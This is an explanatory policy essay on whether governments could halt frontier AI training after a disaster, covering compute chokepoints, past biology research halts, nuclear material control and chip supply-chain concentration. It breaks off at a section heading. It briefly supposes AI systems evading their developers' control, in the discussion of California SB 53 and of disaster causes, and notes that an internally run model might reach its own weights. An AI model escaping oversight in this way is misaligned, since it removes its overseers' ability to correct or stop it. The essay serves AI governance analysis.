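# Could governments halt frontier AI training after a disaster?

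## What would it mean to halt AI training rather than AI use?

A halt on AI training is a government order that forbids companies from making stronger AI models but lets people keep using the ones that already exist. After accidents with other technologies, societies have often stopped a use while letting research continue. The case for treating AI differently is that training one of the strongest models takes a very large number of scarce chips running for weeks or months, while running a copy of the finished model takes a tiny fraction of those chips. Researchers disagree about how much power this dependence on chips would give a government after a catastrophe, and how long that power would last.

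### Making a model and running it

A current AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. When a user types a question, software turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic, in which the weights set how strongly each step affects the next. During training, computers run a huge stock of examples through the model, measure how far its output falls from the target, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that the most computationally intensive stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, which usually takes less computation and a good deal of human labour.

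Inference means running a finished model to produce output, such as an answer or a piece of code. It does not change the weights set during training. An AI agent is a model that software connects to tools, such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Agents also work by inference, but they use much more of it.

Training and using AI both require AI chips, which perform many simple calculations at once. Engineers link the chips into clusters in data centers so that thousands of them can work on one task. This computing power is called compute. Analysts usually measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into "H100-equivalents", named after a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch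 AI, a research group that tracks the industry, bases the conversion on the H100's rated speed of 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second.

A California law of 2025 applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A single H100 chip running at its full rated speed would need about 1,600 years to perform that many, and 20,000 of them would need about a month. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed. According to leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 chips of an older type for 90 to 100 days. An Epoch AI researcher told the same outlet that a run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips.

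### What counts as a disaster

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has a draft definition of an AI disaster. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes it as a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its capacity to cope. The harm can come from an AI system's development, use (including deliberate misuse) or malfunction. The OECD paper classes even an alarming near miss as a hazard rather than a disaster.

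AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a database copy of the California law, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Fifty deaths would be terrible, but most countries could cope using their own resources, so this threshold is lower than the OECD's.

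"Disaster" here means large-scale harm that investigators trace to an AI system, whether a person misused the system or the system took the harmful actions on its own. The term excludes slower damage, such as job losses. The response depends on the cause. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack, the obvious remedies are tighter safeguards and closer checks on users. If an agent broke out of its developer's control, investigators would suspect the methods used to make the model, and would also worry about any more capable model those methods would produce next.

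### Four things a government could stop

The mildest step is to stop a product. A government could, for example, order OpenAI to switch off ChatGPT, a service that combines several models with a chat window, filters and web access. The models' weights would stay on the company's servers, and staff could still run them.

A government could instead forbid the release of new models. Companies could then still finish training a model, but would have to keep it in-house. The effect of such a ban would depend on its wording. Under the California law, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, so a ban on deployment would still let a company use the model internally, such as to write software or speed up its research. (The law deals with internal use separately, by requiring large developers to assess the risks.) A ban also could not reverse the earlier release of an open-weight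 model, because anyone can download the weights and a later order would not recover those copies.

A halt on training acts earlier than a halt on use, because it stops stronger models before their weights exist. It would probably mean a limit on the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) starts from a regime that prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute but allows small runs, or runs aimed at narrow and safe purposes. Inference on existing models continues under this regime.

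Finally, a government could restrict research on methods for getting more capability out of the same chips. This is the closest parallel to a moratorium in laboratory biology, but it is by far the hardest of these steps to police, because enforcers would have to find ideas and the people who have them. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a limit on training becomes less effective as research continues. Barnett therefore expects that governments would need some restrictions on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

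A halt on training would not affect the model that caused the disaster, which already exists, perhaps in many copies. Barnett's regime permits continued inference on the assumption that today's models are not catastrophically dangerous, and a disaster would be evidence against that assumption. A government would presumably have to withdraw the model as well, and use the training halt to prevent successors. If the weights were already public, the halt might be the only one of these measures the government could still enforce.

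### Why training is the easiest to reach

Barnett estimates that training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability so far, may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that the trained model can run on a single cluster of a few chips. Epoch AI's *Train Once, Deploy Many* gives figures of tens of thousands of chips for training and a few dozen for each running copy. By either estimate, training takes at least several hundred times as many chips as running one copy. Inspectors looking for a forbidden training run would therefore be looking for an industrial site, but a single forbidden copy could run on hardware that fits in an office.

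This asymmetry is between a single training run and a single copy of a model. In total, inference uses more compute, because a popular model answers millions of people at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80 to 90 percent of their AI workloads. Data centers could therefore keep serving customers during a halt on training, which would lower the economic cost of the halt and, Barnett hopes, the political resistance to it. But because the same buildings and often the same chips would be doing permitted work, inspectors could not verify the halt just by checking whether a data center was running.

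Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why rules on use would not be enough against the worst risks. First, regulators could never be confident of finding every copy of a model, since people can share weights online and thieves can steal those that a company keeps private. Second, a model could do great harm even if few people used it. A single copy that helped design a new pathogen would be enough, because the design could then spread. They add that a model running only inside its developer's offices may be more dangerous there if security is poor, since it could have access to private code and its own weights.

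Their case for acting on compute starts from three properties. Compute is *detectable*: a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the size that could in theory reach 10^26 FLOP in a month, draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, and it needs a building, a grid connection and permits. It is *excludable*, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if need be by pulling the plug, and a chip busy with one customer's work is not available for another's. And it is *quantifiable*, since an official can count chips and look up their speed. (A fourth property, the small number of firms that make the chips, strengthens the other three.)

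Data and algorithms are different because copying them costs almost nothing. Once a paper describing a new method is online, deleting the original achieves little. Sastry and colleagues recall that the United States government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Their ratings of what goes into AI training, and of what comes out, are as follows:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable |
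|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The trained model | Low | Medium | Low |

These are judgements rather than measurements, and some of the people who made them had an interest in the matter. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out that several of the 19 authors worked at OpenAI and say that suspicion about this is healthy. Still, the contrast between the top row and the bottom one is hard to dispute. By Barnett's figure, the weights of the leading open models come to about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, while the cluster that produced them needs a warehouse with its own electrical substation.

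Training can also be hard to detect. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding it would not reveal what its chips are computing.

### The chokepoint argument

A chokepoint is a stage of production with so few suppliers or sites that whoever controls them controls everything downstream. The argument that governments could halt AI at such a point has five premises:

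1. Dangerous capability needs large training runs.
2. Large training runs need concentrated inputs, above all advanced chips in big clusters.
3. Governments can see those inputs and reach them.
4. After a disaster, governments would choose to act on them.
5. Rival states would do the same, or others could stop them from going ahead.

The argument needs all five premises, though a premise can be partly true. If dangerous models need somewhat fewer chips each year, a halt still delays them, and if one rival with a small stock of chips refuses to take part, a halt may still slow frontier development. A weak premise mostly shortens how long a halt would work or makes it harder to sustain.

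The premise about large training runs has drawn the most direct criticism. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, calls the proposition that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". Developers now get better results by letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem, by giving it tools and memory, and by compressing large models until they run on consumer hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trend, with recent gains coming increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use. Ansari suggests, as an illustration rather than a measured case, that a capability which once took 10^26 FLOP of training might take only 10^24 if the developer made up the difference at inference. By the same arithmetic as before, 10^24 FLOP is a month's work for about 200 H100s, which draw roughly a quarter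 of a megawatt and would be too small an installation to find by satellite.

However, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, from the research institute GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), points out that a model that relies on extra reasoning needs more compute for every running copy. Barnett concludes that dangerous amounts of inference may be feasible only on large clusters, which governments would already be watching. If so, governments would still have a physical chokepoint, but they could no longer cleanly separate training from use. Officials would have to monitor what people do with models, which is more intrusive than counting big training runs. Barnett concedes that the sharp line between training and inference reflects current technology and might blur.

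Specialised models are a separate exception. Heim and colleagues note that AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human performance with fewer than 10^23 operations. A dangerous model of that size would fall below any limit written for general-purpose systems, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover much harmless research. The chokepoint argument is therefore strongest for large general-purpose models and weak for a small model built for a single harmful purpose.

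Measurements of chips cannot settle the premises about political choice. Barnett expects resistance from companies that stand to profit and from a public that has come to depend on AI, and thinks states would accept a long halt only if they could verify that their rivals were complying. Even a government that could find and shut down every large cluster on its territory might prefer, after a disaster, to take one product off the market and let laboratories keep training models.

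## Did halts in biology stop the research or only its uses?

Biology has the longest record of such choices, and it only partly fits the idea that societies stop a use and leave the research alone. Three of the four best-known halts stopped experiments. The fourth stopped a use, and it was the only one that followed a death investigators had traced to the technology. Each research halt covered only certain kinds of experiment and relied mostly on goodwill or on control of public money.

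### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1977

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that researchers make by joining pieces from different organisms. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, until colleagues asked what would happen if it escaped. In April 1974 Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and on 26 July the journal *Science* printed their open letter. They asked researchers to pause some experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the appeal covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* mentions protests from many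 scientists but calls the moratorium "universally observed". No law required researchers to comply, and nobody inspected their laboratories. It probably helped that few groups had mastered the technique and that the request came from leaders of the field.

The conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 ended the seven-month moratorium. Participants agreed that most experiments could go ahead with containment matched to their risk. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US public funder of medical research, turned this into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4. NIH (2026) describes the guidelines as a "term and condition of award" for the institutions it funds, so a company without NIH money could legally ignore them.

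Work outside the listed experiments continued throughout the moratorium. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, midway through it, and one of the inventors co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, went further. Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for recombinant DNA work, and after two crowded hearings the city council voted 5–4 in July 1976 for a three-month moratorium. The Harvard Crimson reported that it covered all recombinant DNA research, but Science for the People's *Current Opinion* limits it to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment and describes it as a "good faith" measure. The narrower version is more likely, since the council set up a citizens' board to study P3 work. The council later extended the halt, by four months according to the same Crimson account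 and by three according to the newspaper's 2023 retrospective, *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Four months fits better with the vote that ended the halt in February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Mayor Alfred Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed that night, and the council let the research continue under special guidelines.

The Cambridge City Council's ordinance built on the NIH guidelines but reached further. It applied to institutions that proposed to use recombinant DNA technology, whether or not they held a federal grant.

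Some of the halted work moved elsewhere. Lydia Villa-Komaroff, a young biologist at Harvard, took her experiments to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. In 1978 a Harvard group under Walter Gilbert tried to clone the human insulin gene at Porton Down, a British military research site, because the NIH guidelines required P4 containment and Harvard had none. Cambridge does not seem to have suffered in the long run. Cambridge Day traces the later biotechnology boom in Kendall Square, next to MIT, to the 1976 debate.

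### A death in a gene therapy trial, 1999

Gene therapy treats disease by delivering working genes into a patient's cells, often inside a disabled virus. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder that diet and drugs kept under control, died on 17 September 1999, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania gave him such a virus in a safety trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the team had treated him even though his blood tests fell outside the trial's limits, and had not properly reported side effects in earlier patients. In January 2000, the FDA stopped all human trials at the university's gene therapy institute.

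The FDA did this with a clinical hold, an order that forbids researchers to give an experimental treatment to people. A hold binds private companies as well as universities because it rests on drug law, not on the terms of a grant. It does not cover work on cells or animals. The Pennsylvania institute gave up running human trials, but its director, James Wilson, stayed and began looking for safer viruses. One of the viruses his laboratory found carries the gene in Zolgensma, which the FDA approved in 2019 to treat a fatal muscle-wasting disease in infants. The halt on use therefore left researchers free to fix the problem that had caused it.

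Elsewhere, even the trials continued. In April 2000 a team in Paris reported that gene therapy had given working immune systems to infants born without them. Some of those children later developed leukaemia, and in January 2003 the FDA paused 27 American trials that used similar viruses. That October, China approved the world's first commercial gene therapy.

This is the closest parallel in biology to switching off an AI product. The FDA could act within months because nobody may start a trial without its permission, and because patients and hospitals are easy to find.

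### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen to give it a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2012 two groups made headlines by adapting H5N1 bird flu to pass between ferrets through the air. This prompted a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*), which was also voluntary. In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories mishandled live anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October 2014 the White House announced a pause in funding, which NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014) attributes to the recent laboratory incidents.

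The pause covered experiments likely to make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air. U.S. Government (2014) acknowledged that such studies help officials judge which viruses could start a pandemic. HHS, the US health department, explained that the government would release no new money for these experiments and had stopped those running under contracts, but that scientists with existing grants were being asked to pause voluntarily.

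Francis Collins, then director of NIH, told the *New York Times* in 2017 that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that the agency had since exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Exemptions had a medical justification, because researchers needed laboratory animals that could catch MERS to test vaccines, and getting them could mean adapting the virus. The pause on the remaining projects lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with a special review of risky proposals.

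The White House asked laboratories without federal money to join the pause, but it could not make them. The pause also left a gap in federally funded research, according to *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group strongly critical of the research. Citing released emails, it reports that NIH managers flagged a grant in 2016 for experiments on hybrid bat coronaviruses, and that an NIH committee let the work proceed. NIH said the experiments fell outside the pause's definition. Whoever was right, the decision depended on how a committee read a proposal, and the experiments were to take place in China.

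### The order of May 2025

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, after years of argument over whether covid-19 had come from a laboratory. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) warns that unrestricted "dangerous gain-of-function research" could cause widespread deaths. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) says the order ended federal funding for such work in "countries of concern" like China and Iran, and in other countries with too little oversight. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for it in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

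NIH was the first federal agency to tell its grant holders what to do. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found that no other agency had done so by 9 May. In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would terminate the covered foreign work and suspend the other covered work, and in July it suspended about 40 projects.

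Deciding which projects to pause was difficult. Staff at NIH's infectious-disease institute listed projects that might be dangerous, then removed those they judged safe. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH calls the removals inappropriate and says that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered staff to submit the full list for a pause. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 tuberculosis projects among the suspended awards and said that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards of all kinds. It argued that most of the tuberculosis studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium already resists drugs or evades the immune system.

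People who wanted a strict ban were unhappy too. Reason (2025) reported that the list contained almost no virology, the field that had caused the alarm, and quoted a critic who accused the officials overseeing virology grants of failing to report dangerous projects. The two complaints are opposites, but both are about how projects were classified. NIH had all of these projects on file and was funding them, yet its own staff disagreed about which ones the order covered.

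The order gave officials 120 days to produce the permanent policy, but they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and released on 28 July, bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society through any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules centred on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the work.

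That breadth worries even supporters of regulation. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting useful work.

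The policy also leaves a large gap because it does not bind laboratories without federal money, which for now are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. According to a footnote, "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research at all American institutions. Purely computational research remains legal and can still receive federal money, even when it designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

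The projects temporarily suspended in July 2025 were still paused about sixteen months later. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up a review body, with deadlines in October and November 2026. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes with entries up to 16 November, still listed the research as paused and showed no guidance from NIH. Roughly half of the suspended projects were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

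### Why laboratories are hard to police

Enforcement of the 2026 policy relies heavily on scientists reporting themselves. The head of a project decides whether it meets the definition of dangerous work and signs a statement saying so. A designated person at the university certifies the application, and the new review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that deny any dangerous work. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But someone has to notice the violation first, which is hard because a laboratory that makes a virus more transmissible looks from the outside like one that studies why the virus spreads.

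Biology also has a great many laboratories. More than 200 American institutions hold permits for the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and far more do ordinary genetic engineering. Hospitals, universities and diagnostic companies all own incubators, centrifuges and machines that copy DNA, and a used DNA-copying machine may cost only a few thousand dollars. Microbes multiply, so a researcher who has one vial can grow more without going back to a supplier. Proposals to govern AI by counting chips depend on the fact that chips can't multiply this way.

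A Canadian experiment showed that the work can require little special material. David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox believed to be extinct in nature, from DNA they had ordered by mail. The project, which became public in 2017, cost about $100,000.

Modern biology projects often have partners in several countries, so a scientist who cannot do an experiment at home may be able to leave it to a colleague abroad. The 2026 policy requires applicants to name their foreign collaborators and bars federal money for work in countries of concern. But a foreign laboratory with its own funding can still do the work, using methods published in journals.

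### Points of control in biology

Biology, like AI, has some points where control is concentrated, and the most important is the public funder. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) calls the agency the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and the pauses of 2014 and 2025 had force because so many laboratories depend on federal grants. Governments have much less of this power over frontier AI because companies pay for the largest training runs themselves. To halt training, a government would need legal authority over the companies or the machines.

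Smallpox is the most concentrated case, with only two authorised stocks remaining: one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and one at a Russian state laboratory in Siberia. Other countries destroyed their samples or handed them over in the years after a 1978 laboratory outbreak in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer. A World Health Organization committee reviews every proposed experiment with the live virus. These controls have restricted research as well as use for more than four decades. However, the vials found in 2014 had sat unnoticed in an NIH building since the 1950s, and the horsepox experiment suggests that controlling the old stocks may not always be enough.

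Suppliers of synthetic DNA could become another chokepoint, since most laboratories buy it instead of making it. Screening means checking the customer and the ordered sequence before shipping. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) starts its history with the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes American practice since then as "a progression of reactive steps". Screening was still not compulsory for every seller in June 2026, when GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reported that scientists, security experts and former White House officials had called for it to be mandatory. In November NIH gave its grant holders until July 2027 to switch to suppliers that follow a national screening policy, a rule that again binds laboratories that take federal money.

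Research on AI training methods would be nearly as hard to police as work on a common bacterium, so the contrast with biology holds only for large training runs.

### Research that people held back from

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases from biology and other fields of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people had strong reasons to pursue but mostly did not. Katja Grace, one of its founders, lists human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A among the examples. In each case, the restraint affected research as well as use.

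Strep A is a bacterium that causes sore throats and rheumatic heart disease, and it kills around 500,000 people a year. In a small vaccine trial in the 1960s, several vaccinated children developed rheumatic fever, the illness the vaccine was meant to prevent. The FDA barred the bacterium and its derivatives from vaccines from 1979 until 2005, and for about three decades hardly anyone tested a strep A vaccine in people. Research halted after a real harm and the halt lasted, but if a safe vaccine was possible all along, the halt also did great harm by delaying it.

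The geoengineering case involved no accident. A Harvard team planned to release a small amount of chalk dust from a balloon to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. In 2021 environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected to a test flight in Sweden, so the team called it off, although the flight would have released nothing. Harvard ended the project in 2024. By then a start-up had begun releasing sulphur dioxide from balloons and selling "cooling credits", so the halt had mainly stopped the more careful group.

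Human cloning is perhaps the best evidence that restraint can spread without a treaty. Many countries forbid cloning a human being, and no one is known to have done it. In the related case of gene-edited babies, the only known offender is the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced the births in 2018 and went to prison for three years.

These cases show that competing countries sometimes all hold back, but not how often, because AI Impacts searched for examples of restraint. And no large industry stood to lose much from a halt on strep vaccines, cloning or balloon flights, whereas AI companies have invested enormous sums in the next generation of models.

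### Nuclear technology

Nuclear weapons are the classic case of control through a scarce input. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes specialised plants. The physics is in textbooks, and governments do not try to stop people from learning it. Under a treaty that took effect in 1970, nearly all states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which measures and accounts for the material. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. Alliances and politics are part of the reason, but the difficulty of getting the material is surely another.

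Better methods have made uranium enrichment harder to control. The first large American enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which needed enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Gas centrifuges do the same work with roughly a fiftieth of the power and fit in underground halls. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a centrifuge plant inside a mountain, and in 2010 North Korea surprised a visiting American scientist with a finished one. Better training methods could weaken a limit on AI compute in the same way.

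The nuclear comparison makes AI look easier to control than it is in two other ways. Inspectors can weigh uranium and find that a kilogram is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. The nuclear powers also wrote these rules mainly for other countries and kept their own weapons laboratories open, although most of them later stopped test explosions. A halt on frontier training would have to begin with the countries that lead in AI, which would give up their own next models.

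Even so, a large training run has more in common with an enrichment plant than with a biology laboratory when it comes to what an inspector would have to find:

| | Laboratory biology | Nuclear weapons material | Frontier AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Thousands of laboratories; two for smallpox | A few dozen enrichment and reprocessing plants | Few, since a run needs tens of thousands of linked chips |
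| Cost of entry | From thousands of dollars for basic work to millions for high containment | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more for the chips |
| What is controlled | Public grants, listed pathogens, human trials | Uranium, plutonium and the plants that produce them | Mainly exports of advanced chips; governments could also control large clusters |
| How easily work moves | Easily, through collaborators, samples and published methods | Slowly, though centrifuges are easier to hide than older plants | Slowly for a cluster; very easily for weights and methods |

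## How few companies and sites does frontier training depend on?

Frontier training depends on one company for the machines that print the most advanced chips and on another for manufacturing nearly all AI chips. It also depends on a handful of cloud owners and developers and around a hundred large data centers. Acting through the two chip suppliers would be the slowest way to halt training, because developers could keep using the chips they have even if production stopped tomorrow. An order to a data center could end a run the same day.

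Most public estimates about the supply chain come from Epoch AI. Companies rarely publish the numbers, so Epoch infers them from company accounts, customs records, building permits and satellite images.

| Layer | Main actors | Governments with authority | When a cut-off would take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | After years, by limiting new factory capacity |
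| Chip fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan; also the United States, Japan and Germany for plants there | After some months, and only for new clusters |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | After about two months or more, and only for new clusters |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | United States; China for Huawei | Within days, but only for chips not yet delivered |
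| Cloud owners | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | At once |
| Data centers | About 100 large sites with roughly half the world's AI compute | Mostly the United States | At once |
| Frontier developers | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | United States; also Britain for Google DeepMind | At once, if the company obeys |

### From lithography to finished chips

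Making the most advanced chips requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print circuits onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If the Dutch government stopped ASML from shipping new machines, factories could keep printing chips with the ones they have, and the main effect would be to stop chipmakers from expanding a few years later. Withholding spare parts and repairs would probably reduce chip production sooner.

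Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the AI chips produced with those machines. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design their own chips and send the designs to TSMC, which accounts for about 90 percent of the world's advanced chip fabrication. The company is building plants in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its facilities are in Taiwan.

Stopping all of TSMC's advanced production would disrupt far more than AI. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American chip designers used only about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor output in 2025. Much of the rest goes into phones and other computers. The same four designers used over 90 percent of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast and expensive kind of memory that sits beside the processor. They also used over 90 percent of advanced packaging, the step in which TSMC joins the processor and the memory into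 one unit. A government that wanted to halt AI chips and spare the phone industry would do better to restrict packaging or memory.

Three companies make nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* puts SK Hynix's share at 50 percent in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33 percent and Micron's at 18 percent. Micron is American, while SK Hynix and Samsung are South Korean, so South Korea's government has authority over companies that supply about five-sixths of the world's HBM.

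None of these cut-offs would take effect immediately, because a chip spends months in production. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC makes the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. If TSMC stopped making processors, chips already in production could keep shipping for up to four months. Buyers need between a few weeks and three months to install them, so new clusters could keep opening for around half a year after the cut-off.

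Stockpiles would extend this further. In January 2026, Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, valued at production cost, of which $8.8 billion was finished products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip component estimates cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same rated speed, so this stock was equivalent to about 700,000 H100s.

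Chips already in use would outlast a cut-off in fabrication. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A cut-off would therefore limit growth, because developers could repeat runs of the size they can already manage but would struggle to make much larger ones. That would matter a good deal in an industry whose stock of compute tripled in 2025, but it would not stop a run in progress.

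Chip design is less concentrated than fabrication. By late 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and more than 66 percent of the computing capacity in use, with Google a distant second. Four of the five largest designers are American, so the US government could stop most deliveries within days, and it has used a version of this power since 2022 to restrict sales to China. The fifth, Huawei, relies on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain and should produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. However, an order to a designer would not disable chips that buyers already have.

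### Who owns the chips and who uses them

To control chips already in service, a government would have to deal with their owners. Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch started from the sales of five chipmakers, assigned the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' research and press reports, and measured compute in H100-equivalents. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and has weaker coverage of the years before 2023, but neither problem seems large enough to overturn the basic finding.

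The same method gives an estimate of about 20 million H100-equivalents bought by companies by the end of 2025. The five hyperscalers accounted for roughly 14 million of these, including about 5 million at Google.

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they train on. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. When a developer rents hardware, a government can give orders to both the developer and the cloud company, and the cloud company can switch off the machines even if the developer refuses to stop. SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, owns most of its compute, and in 2026 it agreed to rent a whole data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

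Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what each of the five largest frontier developers had at its disposal in December 2025, for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, median estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
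| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The ranges for Google and Meta are wide because neither company reveals how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory and the rest of its business. The estimate for OpenAI is firmer because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers.

The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, well under half of the roughly 16 million that were probably running at the time if installation took three months, as Epoch AI assumes. If it took six months, only about 12 million would have been running, and the five would have had about half of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls these estimates more tentative than its usual data work, but concludes that the five probably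 had less than half.

Social media companies use much of the remaining compute to choose posts and advertisements for their feeds, which now run on their own large models. Smaller AI companies also use some of it, as do businesses that run open-weight models or make systems for video, biology and robotics.

Even frontier developers spend only part of their compute on training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and development and serving users. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's 2024 research and development compute went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced released models. The runs a halt would forbid therefore use only a small part of the world's AI compute.

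Ordering only five developers to stop would cost less than a broader halt but would be easier to evade. The order would cover the frontier runs under way today. But others hold at least half of the chips that could do such work, and a company that has never trained a frontier model could rent or redirect enough of them to try. The order would also have to cover the owners of large clusters, whoever their customers are.

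### The largest sites

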